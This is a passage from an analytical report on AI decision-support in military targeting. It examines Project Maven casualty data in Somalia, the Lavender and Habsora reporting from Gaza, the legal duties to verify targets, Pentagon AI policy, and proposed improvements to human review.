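There is reason to suspect automation bias in both campaigns, but no proof. In Somalia, reported civilian deaths from American strikes rose after Maven arrived, but so did the number of strikes, and the rules had recently loosened. In Gaza, Israeli officers described spending about 20 seconds on each person the software had marked. If they are right, they checked very little, but their accounts suggest that orders and permissive rules mattered at least as much as misplaced trust in the software.

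### What Airwars counted in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation published with The Intercept, compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Katrina Manson's book dates the arrival to December 2017, at Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last row, which is deaths divided by strikes.

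| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher death rate accounts for the other 19.

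Even the higher rate of harm could be due to chance. About nine of the earlier strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of the later ones (one in five). If the risk to civilians hadn't changed, a gap at least that wide would still appear roughly a quarter of the time.

Shabibi had no list of the strikes that used Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. The "after" column therefore covers every alleged American strike once Maven was in the country, and it is unclear how many of the 153 involved the software. The article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Airwars identifies Schuyler Moore's statement about the February 2024 strikes in Iraq as the first public link between Maven and particular strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in those strikes.

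The strike counts are uncertain too. Airwars draws on official statements, news reports, photos, videos, social media and internal military documents that journalists obtained, according to The Intercept (2020). It counts strikes that others attribute to the United States as well as those the military has declared. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria help expose covert American strikes but risk including other countries' strikes. A UN analysis described by Horn Diplomat counted 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017, and classed only 14 as "US supported". If another country carried out some of the 64 earlier strikes that Airwars counted, the true "before" figures would be lower and the rise steeper. Similar mistakes in the later period would make the true rise less steep.

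These also aren't all drone strikes. American forces in Somalia have used helicopters, gunships and ground raids as well, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia*, and the published comparison doesn't separate them. Outsiders would struggle to do so, since US Africa Command (AFRICOM) often withholds the details. AFRICOM's *U.S. Forces Conduct Strikes Targeting al-Shabaab*, which covers two days of strikes in November 2025, gives no information about the units or aircraft involved.

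### Looser rules came before Maven

In March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike wouldn't harm civilians. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the change had made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors.

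The number of strikes was rising before Maven arrived. Amnesty counted 14 in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019). Strikes more than doubled in 2017, when Maven was present for only the last few weeks. Maven therefore can't have started the increase, but it may have helped to sustain it, since the project's goals included finding more targets and finding them faster.

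The "before" period also mixes strict rules with loose ones, because about nine of its 24 months came after the rules had changed. A fairer test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version published by The Intercept, concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair answer to anyone who calls Maven a proven way to protect civilians. But a benefit would be hard to detect in these totals, because Maven might have prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused more.

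Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians. The article includes no response from the Pentagon. AFRICOM has disputed earlier criticism of its campaign. In 2019 it said that Donald Bolduc, a former commander of US special operations forces in Africa, had misdescribed its targeting standards, but gave no further details, citing operational security (The Intercept, 2019). Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five deaths.

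### Two strikes up close

Individual cases can reveal more about people's decisions than totals can. On April 1, 2018, about four months after Maven arrived, an American drone strike in Somalia killed 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. They were on their way to visit Luul's brother and had caught a lift with some men, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023).

The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* reports that a secret military investigation blamed faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting by a strike cell whose members considered themselves inexperienced. The investigation also found that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement. An inexperienced team in a hurry can make this kind of mistake without any AI. An outsider who knew only the date and the death toll might have attributed the mistake to Maven.

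In the other case, Maven did play a part, although the strike was in Syria and came from helicopters, not drones. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of the Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who later told NPR that they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

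As far as anyone has reported, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so the commander may not have been following bad advice from a machine. The mistake was about who was in the vehicle, and a camera watching a moving car at night may not have been able to show that. No public account explains what else the commander knew. If the commander would have attacked just as quickly after a soldier spotted the same car 300 metres from the raid, fear of an ambush would explain the decision better than trust in software.

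Users of the early software also had good reason to doubt it. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and sometimes less than 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But crews who saw such mistakes every day would presumably have learned to be careful.

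### Habsora marked buildings and Lavender marked people

The best-known claims about Gaza come from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who published them in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call in November 2023 and April 2024. They concern the early part of the war that followed Hamas's attack on October 7, 2023, and are based largely on interviews with anonymous Israeli intelligence personnel.

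Habsora, or "the Gospel", mostly recommended buildings and other structures to bomb. According to +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, which drew on seven current and former members of the intelligence community, Habsora could generate targets almost automatically and much faster than people had. Arab News reports that analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day.

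The Lavender program ranked Gaza's population by how likely each person was to be a militant, according to +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. The scoring program in Christo's story worked in much the same way. In *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets said the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people Lavender had marked so that the army could bomb them once they entered their family homes.

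According to Abraham, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to thoroughly check the basis for each listing or the raw intelligence. One officer recalled spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. The officers also knew that Lavender made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases, such as marking people with only a loose connection to a militant group, or none.

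If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Confirming that each target was a man was hardly a check on Lavender's selections, because it would remove any women but none of the wrongly marked men. It also wouldn't detect whether anyone else was in the house.

A longer review would have needed more people, but a feasible number. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, they take about 6,200 hours, which 77 people could complete in ten eight-hour days. An Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. That may be true of a full examination of the intelligence, which could take hours per target, but a review could be much shorter than that and still last far longer than 20 seconds.

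Most of these were not drone strikes, as far as the reports show. +972 Magazine describes aircraft dropping heavy bombs on homes and high-rises. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) counts more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023 but does not separate drones from other weapons. None of these accounts describes how drone crews watched their targets or turned away from them.

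### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and called Lavender "simply a database", The Conversation reports. It said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. It had earlier claimed that the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

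The denial and the officers' accounts contradict each other on whether thorough checking was compulsory. A written rule may have existed that officers ignored under pressure or that commanders waived. The military's description of what analysts must do doesn't show how long they spent on it. Even if Lavender is a database, a database that ranks people can still influence who gets bombed.

The accounts of six officers with first-hand experience are substantial evidence that such reviews happened, but not of how common they were. The 20-second figure comes from one of the six. Abraham told GIJN that some of his sources are whistleblowers, while others talk openly because they think Israel's actions in the war are justified. If any of the six belonged to the second group, the accounts would be more credible, since those officers would have no wish to embarrass the army.

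Two years later, writers were still relying on this reporting. Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) repeats the 10% error rate and the "rubber stamp" description, and argues that overreliance on AI "may have already led to civilian casualties" in Gaza and Iran. It repeats the original accounts without confirming them, so "may" is appropriate.

The most direct newer evidence on the officers' psychology comes from 2026 research by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, in which Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from software. This finding and the seemingly contradictory stories about Lavender could both be true, because participants in the experiments made their own decisions, whereas the officers in Gaza reportedly had blanket permission to accept Lavender's list. If the same kind of people are sceptical when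 they decide for themselves but approve targets with little scrutiny during a war, the army's instructions are a more likely cause than a natural trust in machines.

### Why would someone approve a target in 20 seconds?

If an officer approves a recommendation to bomb a house after 20 seconds, automation bias is one explanation. In that case, the officer has a file that casts doubt on the target but doesn't open it, or opens it and believes the software anyway.

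The officer may instead be obeying orders to keep up the pace. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that a senior intelligence officer had set the goal of killing as many Hamas operatives as possible. The same source said that the army sometimes bombed using a rough phone location, to save the time needed to find a more precise one. An officer in this position might distrust the software and still approve the target.

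Commanders may also have decided to accept the deaths. Dawn reported a claim that the army permitted killing 15 to 20 civilians for every junior Hamas operative. +972 Magazine's sources said that the army kept files on how many civilians an attack on each home would probably kill, and that it once knowingly approved killing hundreds to reach a single commander. "Nothing happens by accident," one of them said. Before the war, the army had reserved assassinations for people it had thoroughly assessed and found to be senior Hamas operatives, according to Fortune (2024). With a limit of 15 to 20 civilian deaths, an officer has less reason to spend time checking who else is at home, because the answer is unlikely to stop the strike.

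Finally, the recommendation may be sound. A colleague may have studied the house for a week, in which case the officer only has to confirm that nothing has changed, and it would be sensible to spend 20 seconds on that.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same approval. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that AI can make people feel less responsible for mistakes and so more willing to use force. If she is right, software could help make commanders more permissive. But the explanations need to be distinguished because they call for different remedies. Training officers to question software would do little in a headquarters that punishes them for slowing down.

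The reporting on Gaza is fairly consistent with officers following orders and permissive limits. Officers who knew Lavender's error rate and had permission not to check its output may have judged its reliability accurately, but worked for an army that was prepared to accept the mistakes.

### What the records would need to show

An investigator with access to a command centre's records could test these explanations, because each should leave a different pattern.

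| Explanation | Pattern in the records |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Supervisors approve bad recommendations from software more often than equally bad ones from people, even when they have time to check |
| Orders to keep up the pace | Supervisors approve fewer bad recommendations when the queue is short or commanders relax the quota |
| Permissive casualty limits | The file predicted roughly the number of civilians who died, and the supervisor approved the strike anyway |
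| Sound recommendations | Independent reviewers find few mistakes, even among the fastest approvals |

The patterns would overlap, because busy people are also more prone to automation bias. The comparison between predicted and actual deaths may be the most useful. In the accounts from Gaza, the army often expected the civilian deaths, whereas the investigation into the Somali strike that killed Luul and Mariam described a mistake.

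To make these comparisons, the investigator would need records of who or what proposed each target, when the supervisor opened the file and decided, which sources they looked at, and how many other targets were waiting. The records would also need to include the casualty estimate, the limit in force that day and any reason for a rejection. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* recommends documenting AI's role in every targeting decision. Shabibi's comparison lacked that documentation.

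A rejection rate means little by itself. Two headquarters could each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and each reject 100. If the first rejects 80 wrong recommendations and 20 good ones, it will attack 20 wrong targets. If the second rejects 10 wrong ones and 90 good ones, as random choice would be expected to produce, it will attack 90 wrong targets, even though both have a rejection rate of 10%.

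Review times leave out earlier work on a target, so a more informative measure would be whether supervisors spend longer on recommendations that turn out to be wrong. If they give every target 20 seconds, whether the evidence is clear or doubtful, they probably aren't examining it.

The hardest part is finding out which recommendations were wrong. Residents of the Jamaame area of Somalia reported that civilians died around the time of the American strikes in November 2025. AFRICOM confirmed the strikes but said the evidence didn't meet its standard for linking them to the deaths of 10 to 12 civilians, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*. AFRICOM didn't say whether it had interviewed victims or other witnesses. Ground fighting in the area makes the cause hard to establish, so AFRICOM may be right. But if a military treats unproven harm as no harm,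 its records will class some bad approvals as good ones. Investigators would also need to follow up a sample of rejected targets to learn how many of the rejections were mistakes.

Even complete records from Somalia might cover too few strikes to show whether Maven affected the rate of harm. A study would need about 680 strikes with Maven and 680 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm in one strike in seven and harm in one in five. Airwars counted 217 strikes in the four years. The Iran campaign was large enough, with more than 13,000 targets, but the Pentagon's AI chief credited Maven with helping to strike all of them, which leaves no comparison group. An investigator could still compare targets first proposed by software with those first proposed by a person, and check whether supervisors caught the software's mistakes more or less often than people's.

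## What do law and policy require of the person who approves?

The law of armed conflict requires anyone who plans or approves an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The duty is the same whether a scout or a program proposed the target. But no treaty specifies how much checking a machine's recommendation needs. The Pentagon's best-known policy on human judgement covers weapons but not software that only recommends targets.

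### The duty to verify

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Its principle of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects. Its principle of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Article 57 also requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target isn't civilian, and to choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians low.

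They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. This duty continues after approval, so a Ukrainian pilot who sees that the truck is an ambulance must turn the drone away, even if the officer at the command post approved the strike. Nobody can do that if jamming has cut the link, which is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before launch.

The protocol also requires attackers who are in doubt to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house or school isn't in military use. The US military long rejected this presumption, but in 2023 it revised its law of war manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Such a presumption might not have saved the school in Minab, because the database labelled the building as military and the reviewers apparently had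 no doubts.

Ukraine, Russia, Britain and Australia have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but customary law still binds them. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow because they consider them legally binding. The ICRC's 2005 study of custom lists distinction, proportionality and the duty to verify targets among these rules. The United States accepts the basic duties but disputes some of the protocol's details.

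### How much checking is feasible?

When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, considering all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. A protocol on incendiary weapons, which the United States has joined, contains almost the same definition.

Whether a second look is feasible therefore depends partly on time pressure. A supervisor doesn't have to wait ten minutes for a second drone when a launcher is about to fire. But if the target is a warehouse that has been on a list for a month, a ten-minute wait makes almost no difference, and a supervisor who skips the second look will struggle to argue that it was infeasible.

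The law is less clear when the attacker creates the time pressure. Staff preparing for the first day of the Iran war may have done all they could in the few minutes they had for each target. But the duty also falls on those who plan an attack, and they could have shortened the target list or started later. It would be odd if an army could reduce its legal duties by giving reviewers less time, though courts have offered little guidance on this.

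Better software can make more checking feasible. Before Maven, an analyst might have needed an hour to find a recent picture of a building. If the picture now takes two clicks to find, there is little excuse for not looking at it.

### The reasonable commander

Courts and military lawyers usually judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, not by what came out later. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia based its proportionality test on a reasonably well-informed person making reasonable use of the available information. Someone who had a file but never opened it would struggle to meet that test.

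According to a post on the ICRC's blog, people can't properly understand how AI targeting systems reach their decisions, which creates problems for humanitarian law as a whole. But few commanders could ever use the software if the law required them to understand its reasoning, and they already rely on informants and analysts whose reasoning they can't fully inspect. It seems more sensible to require commanders to know roughly how often the software is right in similar conditions and to have some evidence that doesn't come from it.

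In the earlier example, only 15% of the software's alerts were launchers. A commander who knew that figure and approved a strike based on a single alert would be acting unreasonably. A commander with a well-tested system, a second source and recent video could act reasonably and still hit the wrong vehicle, and the strike might be a tragic but lawful mistake. Commanders who don't know the software's error rate can't tell which of these situations they are in, so they need to do more of the checking themselves.

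Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that commanders are responsible for lethal decisions but that the law sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the kill chain. Defence Secretary Hegseth's assurance to the Senate that "we follow the law and humans make decisions" is therefore compatible with many different ways of using AI.

Allies also describe the human role differently. According to The Cove, Britain refers to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Australia did not sign that statement, and its published doctrine doesn't yet define a standard for approving AI recommendations. In practice, Australian commanders serving with allies work to whatever standard the ally built into the targeting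 tool, though they are accountable under Australian law.

### Directive 3000.09 stops at the weapon

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike.

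The Arms Control Association points out that neither version of the directive clarifies what "appropriate levels" means. The vagueness is useful in practice because some decisions allow far less time than others, but it also makes a breach hard to identify. A headquarters that allowed 30 seconds per target could claim to have judged that level appropriate.

Other parts of the directive are more concrete. According to a Department of Defense summary, developers must test weapons rigorously, and anyone who authorises their use must do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war.

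The directive's exclusions matter most for command centres. The Department of Defense exempts unarmed platforms, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The directive therefore doesn't cover a reconnaissance drone, or Maven as long as it only makes recommendations.

The directive's glossary covers weapons that find possible targets and rank them for an operator, so a drone with that software on board must undergo the testing the directive requires. The same software on a headquarters server could rank targets for hundreds of drones, yet the directive apparently would not apply to it at all.

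The House Armed Services Committee tried to close this gap in its version of the 2027 defence bill. The bill would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about force, including choosing targets and matching weapons to them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight but worried that Congress might not loosen the restrictions fast enough as the software improved.

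A related proposal would write the directive into law. Tsotniashvili, a critic quoted in Oyer and O'Shaughnessy (2026), considers this necessary but warns that without ways to hold people accountable, the law could preserve "the appearance of human control" while actual control erodes.

No revised directive appears to be public. President Trump's June memorandum allowed 90 days for an update, and that period ended on September 3. Two weeks later, Military Times still cited the 2023 text as the Pentagon's policy.

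### The January 2026 strategy

Unlike the directive on judgement, the Pentagon's newer AI strategy concerns speed. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, sent it to senior leaders and combatant commanders on January 9. The strategy instructs them to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables", and states that "speed wins", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

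The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the areas where barriers now count as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The board can't waive the law of armed conflict, but it could apparently waive parts of Directive 3000.09, because the directive is a departmental policy and not a statute. There is no public sign that the board has done so. The possibility gives Congress a practical reason to put the directive into law, whatever the merits of its wording.

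The strategy's measures have the same weakness as Tsvok's in Ukraine. An office that tracks adoption and cycle time, but not wrongful approvals, will see the delay each check causes but little of its benefit.

### Civilian-harm work that stalled

A reviewer who knows how civilians live near a target can make verification more feasible. The Pentagon's August 2022 plan for providing such expertise contains 11 objectives and 133 actions. According to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025. It didn't fully complete any by the deadline at the end of September 2025.

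Slow hiring and poor guidance were partly to blame. In February 2025 officials also proposed cutting or abolishing much of the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the military had already acted as if he had approved the proposal. The steering committee stopped meeting after December 2024, the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian-harm incidents, and the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection lost leaders and many of its staff.

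Some of the lost work directly affects how targets are approved. The plan called for "red teams", independent groups that challenge assumptions to prevent mistaken identification, but the Army halted funding for their instructors. The plan also called for intelligence and operations staff to use standard terms for levels of certainty, but the inspector general found that this work might not meet the plan's intent. If two offices mean different things by "high confidence", the supervisor may approve a target on weaker evidence than they realise.

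The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy disagreed that the Pentagon needed a plan to ensure compliance. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also disputed several conclusions, though the inspector general said the Joint Staff gave no new evidence. The inspector general's report covers the military's work on civilian harm in general and doesn't assess Maven or link the cuts to any particular strike.

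### Three people for responsible AI

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's efforts to use AI responsibly. The efforts are based on ethical principles from 2020 and a 2021 memo with six tenets on topics such as oversight, testing and monitoring. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the principles and tenets apply to decision support as well as weapons. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* uses Maven as one of its examples and cites 378 reported uses of AI across the department by February 2026.

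The division responsible for this work had filled three of its ten authorised posts by then, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). That is one person for every 126 uses, although other parts of the military are supposed to do most of the implementation. Officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. By April, 29 of the 64 planned efforts were incomplete. The council where officials discuss problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

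The GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Four said the requirements for their projects weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and the ten may not be typical of the hundreds that exist. The uncertainty about monitoring is still worrying, because monitoring is how an army would learn that its software had started to mislabel trucks in snow.

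Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described the tenets as "a memo, right, at the end of the day." Supervisors who approve a bad recommendation may therefore not have broken any formal AI rule, because none specified what they should check.

### The approval button

On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, named decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons.

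Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that the people who make the final decision often lack the information, time or ability to challenge the machine. She doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation soon enough to prevent harm, and said that in Ukraine AI has cut some decisions from hours to minutes.

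Mysyshyn's three conditions are a better test than whether a human was in the loop, because an investigator could find out, for a given strike, which sources the supervisor could open, how many minutes they had, and whether a junior officer could reject a target without a superior's permission. Decisions made in minutes can still pass the test, since some checks take seconds.

Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA addressed accountability, and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston addressed auditability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a system and its users reached a decision. The two are closely connected because it is hard to hold anyone accountable for approving a target if nobody can establish what was on the screen.

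### Who answers for a wrong approval?

Suppose software labels a water tanker as a launcher, a supervisor approves the strike, and three civilians die. The supervisor is the obvious person to blame but may be hard to prosecute. To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors generally have to prove that the attacker meant to hit civilians or, in some courts, was reckless about hitting them. A supervisor who honestly believed the label has probably not committed a war crime, even if a more careful person would have recognised the tanker.

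Under ordinary military law, American troops can face charges for negligent dereliction of duty, but a prosecutor has to show what the duty was. A court can apply a rule such as "open the latest video before approving", which is much easier to enforce than "exercise appropriate judgement".

The August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, mentioned earlier, shows that a fatal mistake can go unpunished. The Air Force's inspector general blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns but found that no law had been broken, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

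Commanders have wider duties under Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol, which require them to prevent and punish breaches by the people they command. They can be responsible if they had information that should have warned them of a breach and failed to act. These rules are hard to apply to AI mistakes, because software isn't a subordinate, and a supervisor's honest error may not be a crime that the commander should have prevented.

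The case against commanders for their own decisions is stronger. Suppose a commander knows that 10% of the names on a list are wrong and still orders 20-second reviews. The commander doesn't know which targets are civilians but knows that some probably are. The law is unsettled on whether that amounts to recklessness. Lists that people compile contain errors too, so an error rate alone can't make every attack unlawful. The case against the commander would be much stronger if a ten-minute check could have removed most of the mistakes and there was time to do it.

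Responsibility is clearest for the state, which answers for what its armed forces do, whether a breach began with a tired analyst or a faulty model. Victims don't have to identify the officer at fault, and the UN mission on Minab could reach a finding about the United States without dividing the blame between people and software. A finding still requires a breach, and a state can argue that its forces did everything feasible. Getting compensation is even harder, because international courts generally can't hear a case unless the state has accepted their jurisdiction.

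Suppliers are the least likely to be legally responsible. *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight* (Batt, 2026) argues that humanitarian law constrains both Anthropic and the Pentagon, and accuses the US of war crimes in Iran for "mass-approving" targets without meaningful review. The public evidence doesn't show how long those reviews took, so the accusation goes beyond the evidence. Company staff could in principle be complicit if they knowingly helped to commit a war crime, but supplying software that later makes a mistake is very different.

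Families would also struggle to sue a supplier in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that military contractors can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had disclosed the dangers it knew about. A contract can settle whether Palantir or the Pentagon must keep the data accurate, but it can't remove the supervisor's duty to verify the target.

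Except in the state's case, the outcome depends on proving what particular people knew, which may be impossible if nobody kept records. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that the Pentagon, when asked about American strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it couldn't determine whether AI had been used. Central Command found no indication that AI played a part in the targeting. Both statements could be true, but Central Command's finding means little if the records couldn't have shown AI's role.

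### The weapons talks in Geneva

The main international talks concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. After more than ten years of discussion, the treaty's review conference in November 2026 gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, Anews reports.

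About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome of the talks a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged governments to act on a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument.

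The group's subject is lethal autonomous weapons systems, and published accounts of the outcome mention no mandate on decision support. The talks would therefore not cover a Maven user who approves 200 targets a shift, as long as a person formally makes each decision. Still, if states agreed that human control requires enough time and information to refuse a strike, critics could hold command centres to the same standard.

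Decision support does come up in a separate UN process on military AI in general. In June 2026 governments and experts met in Geneva for three days of informal exchanges. Ingvild Bode, a professor at the Center for War Studies in Denmark, spent part of a session on human agency, which she considers a neglected part of human judgement and control, according to the notes in Bode (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the same meeting, covers the use of AI in deciding whom to target and how to weigh expected civilian harm. Supervisors in command centres make these decisions, but the governments in Geneva had no treaty to negotiate.

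## Which changes improve supervision?

No published study appears to have tested any of the changes below on people who approve real strikes. The best evidence comes from laboratory experiments on other tasks and from the mistake at Minab, which shows what a particular check could have caught. On that evidence, the most promising changes are easy ones that apply before a target reaches the supervisor, such as making old records expire and requiring a second source that doesn't share their errors.

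### What changed after Minab

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays the report. Central Command has also added more open-source (public) data to give analysts a clearer picture of civilians near a target, and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

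One of Bloomberg's sources said that Palantir's new tools "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Whether such a tool would have identified the school depends on the data it checks.

| What the re-review reads | What it would probably find at Minab |
|---|---|
| The main targeting database | An IRGC facility, with nothing to contradict the label |
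| The analysts' notes from 2019 as well | A remark that the site had changed |
| Satellite pictures from several years | A new wall, separate entrances and a football pitch |
| Public maps and websites | A school, by name |

The added data therefore probably matter more than the added AI. A model that rereads only the targeting database will repeat the database's mistake, however capable the model is. It isn't public which of these sources the re-review covers, or whether anyone has connected the system that held the 2019 notes.

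Using the same model to propose a target and to review it creates a similar problem. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which shared models reduce the variety of thinking that lets someone notice what the models miss. If a model mistakes a school's assembly yard for a parade ground when proposing the target, it will quite likely make the same mistake in review.

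Public data can miss civilian buildings. The school in Minab had a website, but a village clinic may not. A search that finds nothing should therefore leave the building's use unknown, rather than count as evidence that it is military.

Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and staff drop the school from their target list, the database will still list the building as a military site until someone changes the record. Until then, another headquarters could pick the same building as a target.

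The upgrade could even make staff less careful, since some already expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before it had these tools. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets have outdated labels, and staff working alone find half of them, leaving 10. If a tool finds 40% and staff still find half of those it misses, about 6 remain. If staff stop checking and rely on the tool, 12 remain, more than if they had no tool. A tool that found 80% would leave only 4 even if staff stopped checking. Supervisors therefore need to know what share of outdated records the new Maven catches, but nobody has published that figure.

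Some defence officials and experts privately warn that the chance of a repeat is still high, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru. Their worry seems reasonable while the old databases remain in use. Even a perfect version of Maven would not prevent every such error. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people in October 2015, before Project Maven existed.

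Independent testing would settle some of this. The Pentagon could give the tool several hundred old records of sites that have since changed and count how many it flags. But another article in War on the Rocks argues that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale the Pentagon needs. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) finds that the companies that build language models set most of their own safety standards, and that the military has adopted the models much faster than anyone can test them for real-world risks.

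### Expiry dates on target records

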